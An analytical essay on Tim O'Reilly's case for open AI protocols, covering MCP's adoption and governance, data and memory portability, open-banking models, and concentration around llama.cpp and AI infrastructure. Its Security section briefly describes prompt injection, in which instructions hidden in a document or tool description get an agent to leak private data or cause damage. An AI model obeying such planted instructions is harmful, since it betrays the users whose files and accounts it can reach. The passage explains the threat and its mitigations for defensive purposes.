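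Anil Dash's *MCP is the coming of Web 2.0 2.0* (2025) uses "Web 2.0" for the generation of sites, such as Flickr and Del.icio.us, that offered open APIs so that developers and users could combine their data in unexpected ways. Dash had helped build a tool that let people analyze their own activity on social networks, but the networks shut off the APIs it relied on, which ended both the product and the company. He adds that some of the people who ran those networks now run the platforms at big AI companies.

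Dash is nonetheless hopeful about MCP because he thinks programmers who are used to connecting everything will demand that platforms stay open. But Web 2.0 developers wanted open APIs just as much and had no way to stop companies from closing them.

Anthropic's dispute with Windsurf, a coding application, was over access to models rather than data. In June 2025, when OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, Anthropic cut off most of the company's direct access to Claude. An Anthropic co-founder said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Anthropic created MCP, but the protocol does not require a company to sell its model to a competitor.

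Some of these restrictions have since eased. The OpenAI deal collapsed, another company bought Windsurf, and Anthropic restored Windsurf's access in July 2025. That October, Slack announced an MCP server and a search interface that let AI applications search a workspace, but its terms still barred outside companies from copying messages in bulk to build their own index. Slack could therefore adopt MCP and still control outside companies' access to workspace data.

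ChatGPT users can now move more easily too. Claude's app makes switching simple for people who know where to look, according to Shanklin (2026) in *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information*. This weakens lock-in for anyone who wants to leave for good. But someone who wants two assistants to work from the same up-to-date memory needs continuing access, which *Protocols and Power* calls for.

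### Open banking as a model

Their first remedy was a legal right of access, modeled on the European Union's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2). Under PSD2, the maker of a budgeting app must get a license by showing a financial regulator that it can protect customers' data. A customer who wants the app to see her bank account then chooses her bank in the app and proves her identity to the bank in two ways, such as a password and a code on her phone. After that, the app can read her transactions through the bank's API. A company with the right license can also start payments from the account when she asks. The bank must provide this access free, even to a competitor.

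In the United States, banks and financial technology companies formed the Financial Data Exchange (FDX), which maintains a common API standard. As Moure and colleagues explain in the longer August 2025 version of their paper, FDX is voluntary, covers data but not payments, and gives nobody a legal right to access. Even so, it carried 114 million customer connections. Moure and colleagues suspected that US open banking might be "moving backwards". JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, complained that intermediaries created security risks and strained the banks' systems.

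AI would need both guaranteed access, which PSD2 provides, and a format, which FDX supplies. The paper proposes that companies the EU designates as gatekeepers, along with the major AI model providers, give accredited developers free access to a user's data if the user consents. Developers could read the data and also act for the user, for example by sending an email. The right would cover what users supply, what the service observes them doing, and inferences that materially shape the service, including an AI system's memory.

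A bank transaction has a date, an amount and a payee, and these mean the same thing at every bank. Even so, FDX, a standard for sharing financial data, defines 660 separate data elements. AI context includes code, conversations, work habits and remembered facts such as "has a child", and nobody has agreed which of these should count as the core record.

The law is also least settled for inferences, which may be the most valuable data. European portability rights generally cover the data people provide and the activity a service observes, but exclude what the service infers. California treats inferences as personal information that people may ask to see, but a right to see them may not include a right to transfer them. Ownership can also be harder to settle than it is for a bank account, which usually has one or two holders. A Slack thread contains messages from everyone who took part, so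 one person's consent may not be enough to hand it to an outside agent.

This remedy would answer the objection if governments adopted it, but it gives up some of what O'Reilly values in protocols. His architecture of participation lets people build without permission, whereas PSD2 requires developers to get a license before reading any account. The paper also recommends rate limits to prevent abuse, which is the tool Slack used, so a regulator would have to decide whether a given limit protects users or the company.

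Nottingham sees the same need for law. He points out that, unlike legal regulation, technical standards are voluntary, and that a government that requires interoperability will need specifications for companies to follow. The EU's Digital Markets Act already requires designated gatekeepers to give users, and third parties the users authorize, free access to the users' data. Moure and her co-authors suggest small experiments under that law before anything broader.

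They also want limits on how companies use the data once it moves. An assistant could use the fact that someone is vegetarian to suggest a restaurant, but could not mine therapy-like conversations to target advertisements. Users could correct or delete what an assistant remembers, and it would not keep sensitive questions in its long-term memory unless the user chose to allow it.

### Who holds the memory

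An AI application can be both an MCP client and an MCP server, so in principle ChatGPT could offer its memory of a user to Claude in the same way that a database offers a search tool. Users could instead keep their memory in a separate "hub" that every assistant reads from and writes to. Moure and colleagues considered the technology feasible in 2025, but AI companies had a strong incentive to keep the data. They suggested that if voluntary measures failed, competition authorities should treat forcing customers to use a company's own memory system as illegal tying, which means making people buy one product to get another.

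The AI Disclosures Project has since launched the Open Memory Protocol Initiative to develop open specifications for portable memory. Its $30,000 grant request on Manifund, *Interoperable Agent Memory*, describes a working prototype that reads the session histories of more than a dozen coding agents, converts them to a common form and makes them searchable through MCP. The group plans to submit a draft specification to the Internet Engineering Task Force.

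The prototype works because coding agents save their histories as files on the user's computer. A chatbot's history is normally on the company's servers, where outside software cannot open it directly. Even the coding tools can change their file formats without warning and break the software that reads them. The prototype also only reads memory, and letting one agent write to a store that others rely on raises harder questions about permission. The proposal acknowledges that vendors may have enough lock-in to refuse to cooperate.

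Others are working on the same problem separately. *The Future of Personal AI* (2026), a Stanford report, proposes a Human Context Protocol. The software company MacPaw describes its own format in *Portable Memory*. W3C's *AI Agent Memory Interoperability Community Group* is drafting another specification, though such groups do not issue official web standards. O'Reilly would probably welcome the competition, since he prefers standards that win through use. But if no major assistant adopts any of these proposals, they will get little use, and a winner may not emerge.

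The large companies have started to say how far they would support portability. Interoperable Context (2026), a letter dated 7 December 2026 from OpenAI, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Notion, commits them to expanding support for standards that let customers carry documents, instructions and skills between agents. O'Reilly has argued for much of this, and the promise is notable coming from Notion, one of the companies that had limited Glean. But the companies also write that users and platforms "may reasonably expect" conversation histories and memories to stay private within one agent or platform.

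Privacy is a weak reason to stop people from sharing their own memories with another assistant, even though it is a good reason to keep a stranger's software away from those memories. The exception covers the data that *Protocols and Power* identified as the main source of lock-in, so the letter concedes only the easier part of O'Reilly's demand.

### Chips, data centers and the software between

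Even if every service opened its API and every assistant shared its memory, somebody would still have to train and run the models. In 2024 David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued in *Nature* that even the most open AI models leave power with the few companies that have the computing capacity to build and run them at scale. Training has since spread somewhat, particularly among Chinese companies that release open weights, but it still takes a lot of capital.

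People might avoid this concentration by running models on their own computers. The open source program llama.cpp, which Georgi Gerganov started in March 2023, made this practical for many people. It stores a model's parameters at lower precision, so a seven-billion-parameter model fits in an ordinary computer's memory. In *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center*, Lee, Li and Widder (2026) examined 7,681 changes accepted into the project by March 2026 to see who was shaping it.

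They found that participation had widened, but control had shifted away from individual contributors. Users could run models without paying a cloud provider, and makers of less dominant chips could add support for their own hardware. But individual contributors' share of accepted changes fell from roughly 65% in the early months to about 30% in 2026. NVIDIA went from doing almost none of the work on the project's support for Vulkan, a graphics standard for chips from any maker, to doing about half. One NVIDIA contribution added a feature that runs only on NVIDIA hardware.

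In February 2026 Gerganov and his core team became employees of Hugging Face, the main distributor of open models. The code kept its open license. Hugging Face now hosts the models, employs the maintainers of the software that runs them, and has helped write the tools that convert the models into a format the software can load. Lee and her co-authors argue that local AI "raises the floor of participation without necessarily raising its ceiling".

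Their evidence comes from one project, and counting accepted changes measures engineering work, not market power. They do not show that Hugging Face or NVIDIA has shut anyone out, and the license lets dissatisfied developers start their own version. Still, llama.cpp is a good example of Nottingham's point that concentration removed from one place can reappear in another.

O'Reilly grants most of this objection in his June 2026 essay on AI sovereignty, the ability of countries to use AI without depending on a few foreign suppliers. He calls infrastructure the layer where capture is "hardest to undo", since a country can adapt an open model far more easily than it can obtain data centers and electricity. He warns that if only the models are open, the owners of the infrastructure will gradually take back what others have gained.

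O'Reilly wants governments to build public capacity for AI, as Brazil has done for vaccines. Brazil's public institutes Fiocruz and Butantan manufacture vaccines, and the country maintains the laboratories and trained staff to make what it most needs without trying to compete with Pfizer across the board. O'Reilly writes that sovereignty without industrial policy is "wishful thinking". He also imagines an "intelligence grid" that would send each task to a large remote model or a small local one, depending on cost, privacy and the user's preferences.

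O'Reilly advises newcomers not to copy the leading companies. He observes that Mastodon and Bluesky tried to rebuild Twitter with better rules, and neither has grown as large as hoped. He suggests working at layers that a centralized model "structurally can't reach", such as open agent protocols, local democratic institutions and specialized problems that the global market neglects. Protocols are a doubtful example, because OpenAI, Google and Microsoft already support one, MCP.

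O'Reilly's call for public capacity addresses the objection, but it turns an argument about technical standards into one about public spending. Protocols can make a public data center easier to use and to substitute for a private one, but they cannot pay for it. Current AI, a public-private partnership that O'Reilly praises in *Why Open Source Matters for AI*, had secured about $400 million of a planned $2.5 billion over five years. O'Reilly estimates that the data centers needed to run open models at scale cost tens of billions of dollars to build, and their owners, public or private, would still have to buy chips through supply chains that a few countries control.

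## What the Model Context Protocol has changed so far

Companies have been building on MCP for two years. Many people expected it to become the HTTP of AI, but O'Reilly's own comparison is looser.

The HTTP comparison was already common by the spring of 2025, when Jim Zemlin of the Linux Foundation reported in *AI's "HTTP Moment" Is Here* (2025) that "folks have been saying MCP is the next HTTP." He broadly agreed, but thought universal acceptance would depend less on MCP's technology than on neutral governance, which he believed every lasting standard needs. Zemlin had an interest in that conclusion because the Linux Foundation provides neutral governance and now hosts MCP.

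Others compared MCP to different precedents. The journalist Timothy B. Lee suggested in *How AI agents got good at using tools* (2025) that MCP could do for agents what TCP/IP did for networking. In *MCP Co-Creator on the Next Wave of LLM Innovation* (2025), David Soria Parra told Yoko Li that his specification was "very boring" and that he hoped it would lead to something like the existing world of APIs.

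O'Reilly's March 2026 essay in Asimov's Addendum lists MCP with TCP/IP and HTTP as a communication protocol, and argues that it changed the AI market. AI companies had been racing to own the dominant platform, as Microsoft did with Windows. After MCP, he writes, the landscape "looked more like a web", with room for many winners. He says other protocols may supersede MCP but thinks the change will last. MCP's failure would therefore not refute his claim, but the claim can be tested by checking whether developers can change models more easily and whether any company controls the connections.

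### Custom GPTs and skills

In December 2025 O'Reilly contrasted skills and MCP servers with OpenAI's custom GPTs. People made custom GPTs by giving ChatGPT instructions and uploading files. Others could use them through OpenAI's store, but could not easily see how they worked, copy the best parts or fix mistakes. A skill is a text file that anyone can edit, and O'Reilly described an MCP server as a code repository that anyone can clone. He wished OpenAI would publish ChatGPT's study mode, which quizzes students and adjusts to their answers, as a skill. Medical teachers could then read and adapt its instructions.

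O'Reilly warned that GPTs could become more open and skills more closed. Within a year, OpenAI had begun to abandon custom GPTs. Its workspace agents, introduced in April 2026, use skills. By August, personal accounts could no longer create or publish GPTs, according to an OpenAI help page quoted in the forum post *Custom GPT does not reuse an Action response* (2026). Most enterprise customers lost that ability on 26 October. OpenAI's *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces* gives 11 December 2026 as the standard retirement date for GPTs and directs creators to plugins, which combine reusable instructions, reference files and connected apps.

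O'Reilly was right about the format. Openness is less certain, because a company can package readable files and still keep them in a closed store. Agent Plugins 1.0, described on the Agentic AI Foundation's blog, does provide an open format for packaging skills and MCP servers for any compatible application.

O'Reilly's description of MCP servers has held up less well. People can read the code of an open source server they run on their own computer, but when a company runs the server remotely, they can see only its tool descriptions and results. Many of the July 2026 changes to MCP were meant to make remote servers easier to run. The web has the same limit, since "View Source" shows the page a site sends but not the software that produced it.

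By the summer of 2026, O'Reilly thought skills might fade, as the programming languages Perl and PHP had, and he would not mind if something better replaced skills. He was more worried by the developer Drew Breunig's point that, with each new version, the leading labs move more of a product's behavior out of editable instructions and into the model's weights, where outsiders can neither see nor change it. If that continues, a readable skill will have less influence over what the model does.

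### Two years of adoption

OpenAI announced support for MCP in late March 2025, four months after its release, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind followed on 9 April.

Soria Parra told OpenUK in July 2026 that every AI company had the same integration problem, so adopting MCP was "simply rational". Zemlin saw a more strategic motive, that companies often give away whatever makes their main product more valuable, as Google did with Kubernetes, its software for running applications across many machines. OpenAI could adopt a shared protocol and still keep its users through ChatGPT's memory. If he is right, a company's support for MCP is weak evidence of how open the rest of its business is. Soria Parra said in the same interview that Anthropic itself believes proprietary models are the safest for widespread business use.

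In *Open Protocols Can Prevent AI Monopolies*, Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) put the number of MCP servers at "well over 5,000" in July 2025. That September, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists referred to hundreds of servers. A definitive count is impossible because anyone can publish a server without registering it.

On 28 July 2026, the official Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of the main software kits for building with MCP. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), published the same day, reported more than 400 million, a fourfold increase that year. Neither figure is a count of users, because automated systems can download the same kit every time they rebuild a program.

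Tool calls are better evidence. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that calls from ChatGPT users reached 98 times their January level by August, after more than doubling in a month. But the foundation doesn't give the January figure, and a single request can produce several calls, such as searches of a calendar, Slack, email and Google Drive to prepare for a meeting. OpenAI was also making connected tools easier to find at the time.

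Individual companies' figures are easier to interpret. The email service Resend passed a million MCP calls in a month. At Honeycomb, which helps engineers monitor their software, agents now make nearly 20% of monthly interactive queries. The growth is too widespread to dismiss, although companies with good results are more likely to share them.

### Which servers developers favor

O'Reilly's own group made the most detailed study of what people build with MCP. In *MCP in Practice*, Rosenblat, Strauss and colleagues (2025) examined 2,874 servers from the PulseMCP directory. They measured use indirectly by each project's stars, which are like bookmarks or "likes", on the code-sharing site GitHub. They had OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini sort the servers into 15 categories by name and description, then checked the top 50 by hand. Those 50 had about 70% of all the stars.

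| Group of servers | Share of all stars |
| --- | --- |
| Top 10 servers | 45.7% |
| Top tenth of servers (about 287) | 88.3% |
| Computer and web automation | 24.8% |
| Software engineering | 24.7% |
| Database and search | 23.1% |

Three of the 15 categories, shown in the last three rows, received 72.6% of the stars. The most popular servers let agents change things as well as read them in every category except finance and database search, where a mistaken change could do the most damage.

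The star counts for the top servers probably overstate MCP use, because GitHub counts stars for a whole project. Browser Use, which lets AI operate a web browser, had 61,000 stars, but many of the people who gave them may never have run it as an MCP server. MindsDB, a data tool also in the top ten, had collected stars for years before MCP existed. The study also left out repositories containing several servers and those whose star counts the team could not retrieve, which may have excluded some popular servers. Services that companies host without publishing the code have no stars. Rosenblat and his colleagues say that such concentration seems typical of developer tools, so even accurate figures would not show that MCP caused the concentration.

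They worry that a few companies could cut off the tools most people rely on. Their top ten is fairly reassuring, because only three of the servers (GitHub, Context7 and Framelink) depended on a single cloud service with no local substitute. The Blender server, for making 3D models, could run without an internet connection, and MindsDB worked with several competing databases. Independent developers wrote the Blender server and Framelink, which passes Figma designs to an AI model, without endorsement from the makers of Blender or Figma.

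Two of the ten, Browser Use and Playwright, have an agent click through websites as a person would. This is inefficient, since the agent may read several pages to find a fact that one API request would return, and sites that block bots can stop it. Developers use this method anyway because many services have no usable API or restrict the one they have. HTTP is still more open than MCP in this respect, because an agent can try to read any page published for people, even if the publisher objects, while an MCP server needs an API or some other means of access.

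### Governance after Anthropic

Nobody owned HTTP by the time it became commercially important. CERN, the physics laboratory where Tim Berners-Lee worked, put the web's software in the public domain in 1993, and the Internet Engineering Task Force later standardized the protocol in a process open to anyone.

Anthropic took a comparable step on 9 December 2025, when it gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation. Founding "Platinum" members, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, contributed $350,000 each, according to *How to Prevent Open Standards from Getting Captured Again* (Asimov's Addendum, December 2025). *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (Axios, 2026) reports that the foundation has since grown from fewer than 40 members to more than 250.

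Anthropic still has influence over MCP. Soria Parra, who still works there, was a lead maintainer of the specification in July 2026, though the core maintainers also include Nick Cooper of OpenAI. O'Reilly calls the foundation "at least a partial guarantee" of MCP's independence, which seems fair.

MCP has also been less stable than HTTP. Web servers still answer requests in a version of HTTP from 1997, while MCP reached its fifth specification in 20 months. The fifth specification broke software that depended on sessions. Until then, as the Agentic AI Foundation acknowledges, the maintainers had no formal policy for removing features, and breaking changes could arrive without warning. They now have to give at least 12 months' notice before removing a feature.

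### Security

Moure and her co-authors wrote in July 2025 that weak security had held MCP back. The early web was insecure too, and encryption came later. MCP has an additional problem because a browser mostly displays what it receives, whereas a model may act on it. A document or tool description can contain instructions that the model follows as if they came from its user. If the model can also read private files or send email, following those instructions can expose data or do damage.

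A server can also change after someone has approved it. In November, Willison (2025) posted an argument that this is an advantage, because models read a server's descriptions afresh each time and a company can therefore revise them at any time without breaking anyone's code. But the description a security team reviewed may not be the one the model reads later.

The July 2026 specification closed some gaps in how users grant access. A client must now check which authorization server sent a response, and it may not reuse one server's credentials with another. These rules make access harder to steal, but they do little to stop an agent with proper access from following bad instructions. Developers therefore also limit what each agent may do and require human approval for risky actions.

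### Protocols beside MCP

Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) looked like a possible rival to MCP when it appeared in April 2025, though Zemlin wrote that it lacked widespread backing. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) reports that more than 150 organizations support A2A. IBM merged its competing protocol into A2A in August 2025, and A2A joined MCP at the foundation a year later.

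MCP connects an agent to tools and data, while A2A lets one agent hand work to another. Under A2A, an agent publishes a "card" that describes what it can do and how to reach it. Huawei uses A2A to connect Celia, the assistant built into its phones, with agents inside other companies' apps. Tencent's WeChat is adding support so that people can start messages and calls through an assistant.

HTTP also depends on other protocols, and Zemlin expected AI to settle on several. Shopping agents already have separate protocols for finding products, authorizing a purchase and paying. The Harvard Library Innovation Lab's *Agent Protocols Tech Tree*, a February 2026 map of the field, shows MCP as widely adopted and interoperable memory as not yet existing. O'Reilly's group considers interoperable memory necessary for competitive AI markets.

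### Can agents do without MCP?

Connecting a server with a thousand tools may fill much of the model's context with tool descriptions before any work begins. At a 2026 conference in New York, Soria Parra said this was a problem with clients, not the protocol, according to a summary by Ross Williams of the software company Aqfer. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, loads a description only when the model needs it, which cut token use by about 85% on real workloads.

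Other critics ask why an agent needs MCP when it can run ordinary command-line programs, write code or call an API directly. Moure and her co-authors conceded in 2025 that code may be more efficient for repeated tasks. O'Reilly has observed that Unix utilities are now the common language of AI agents, more than 50 years after their invention. OpenAI's Cooper told the Agentic AI Foundation that he had thought about the question for a year, and declined to pick a side.

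The need for MCP depends on who is using the agent. A programmer's agent can use a computer and read a program's manual. Someone who asks a chatbot to check a calendar needs a safe way to grant it access, and MCP provides one. In June 2026 Willison quoted a comment by Sean Lynch that the ideal MCP may be "just an auth gateway for the API and nothing else", which Lynch thought would still be a win. MCP would then have a much smaller role than HTTP, but it would be hard to replace.

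### Switching models

Moure and her co-authors expected MCP to make switching between models "far easier", and it does so for tools. A company that has built an MCP server for its support database can connect the server to Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini without rewriting it.

The rest of the agent has become harder to move between providers. Developers used to manage the exchange between model and tools in their own programs, so changing models meant sending the same messages to another company. In March 2025 OpenAI released its Responses API, which runs that exchange on OpenAI's servers and can call MCP servers from there. Google later released something similar, and Anthropic now handles some of the same work on its own servers. As the December 2025 article in Asimov's Addendum points out, a developer who relies on one of these services has to change the agent software along with the model.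 The provider's own search tool may also respond faster than an outside MCP server, because the request doesn't have to leave the provider's network. The article suggests letting developers host their MCP servers next to the agent.

MCP's "sampling" feature helped with model independence by letting a server that needed a model, perhaps to summarize a Reddit post, use whichever one the user's application was running. Soria Parra told Li in 2025 that without sampling, the server's developer had to commit to one AI company's software and ask users for a key. Few applications supported the feature. He noted that companies selling fixed-price subscriptions had a reason to avoid it, since outside software could then use those subscriptions like an API. The July 2026 specification deprecated sampling, and the foundation advises developers to have their servers call a model's API directly. Most servers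 only offer tools and are unaffected, but developers whose servers need a model now have to choose a supplier.

There is little direct evidence of customers switching between AI providers. Downloads and tool calls measure use of MCP, which would rise just as fast if every customer stayed with one provider. O'Reilly used a zip file to move his own project from Anthropic's model to OpenAI's in 2026.

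### Where the bottleneck went

Soria Parra and his colleagues expected far fewer MCP clients than servers, so they put the difficult parts of the protocol into the client and made servers easy to write. This has let more people build tools, but it also favors companies that can afford to build an excellent client. The web developed similarly, with an enormous number of sites and a handful of browsers.

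Tool search produced the 85% saving in Claude Code. Shortly before giving MCP away, Anthropic added it to its own development kit but left the protocol unchanged. Asimov's Addendum did not think Anthropic meant to gain an advantage, but warned that MCP could work best in one company's products even if the standard stayed open to all. It cited the precedent of Android, which is open source. Manufacturers that wanted Google's app store had to install other Google apps too, and many outside apps came to depend on Google's services. In 2018 the European Union ruled much of this illegal and fined Google €4.34 billion.

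AI companies also decide which servers their users see first. Claude's connectors directory listed just over 950 servers in July 2026, a fraction of those in existence, and developers whose tools aren't listed have a harder time finding customers. This gives a new power to the same companies that O'Reilly hoped protocols would restrain. MCP has mostly moved the bottleneck, although there is not much evidence yet that anyone has abused the new position.

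In the best-documented case so far, OpenAI used MCP in its kit for putting other companies' apps inside ChatGPT, but added poorly documented features that it did not intend for other assistants. Researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic then worked with the open source project MCP-UI to propose a shared version. It is now an official MCP extension called MCP Apps, and Claude supports it.
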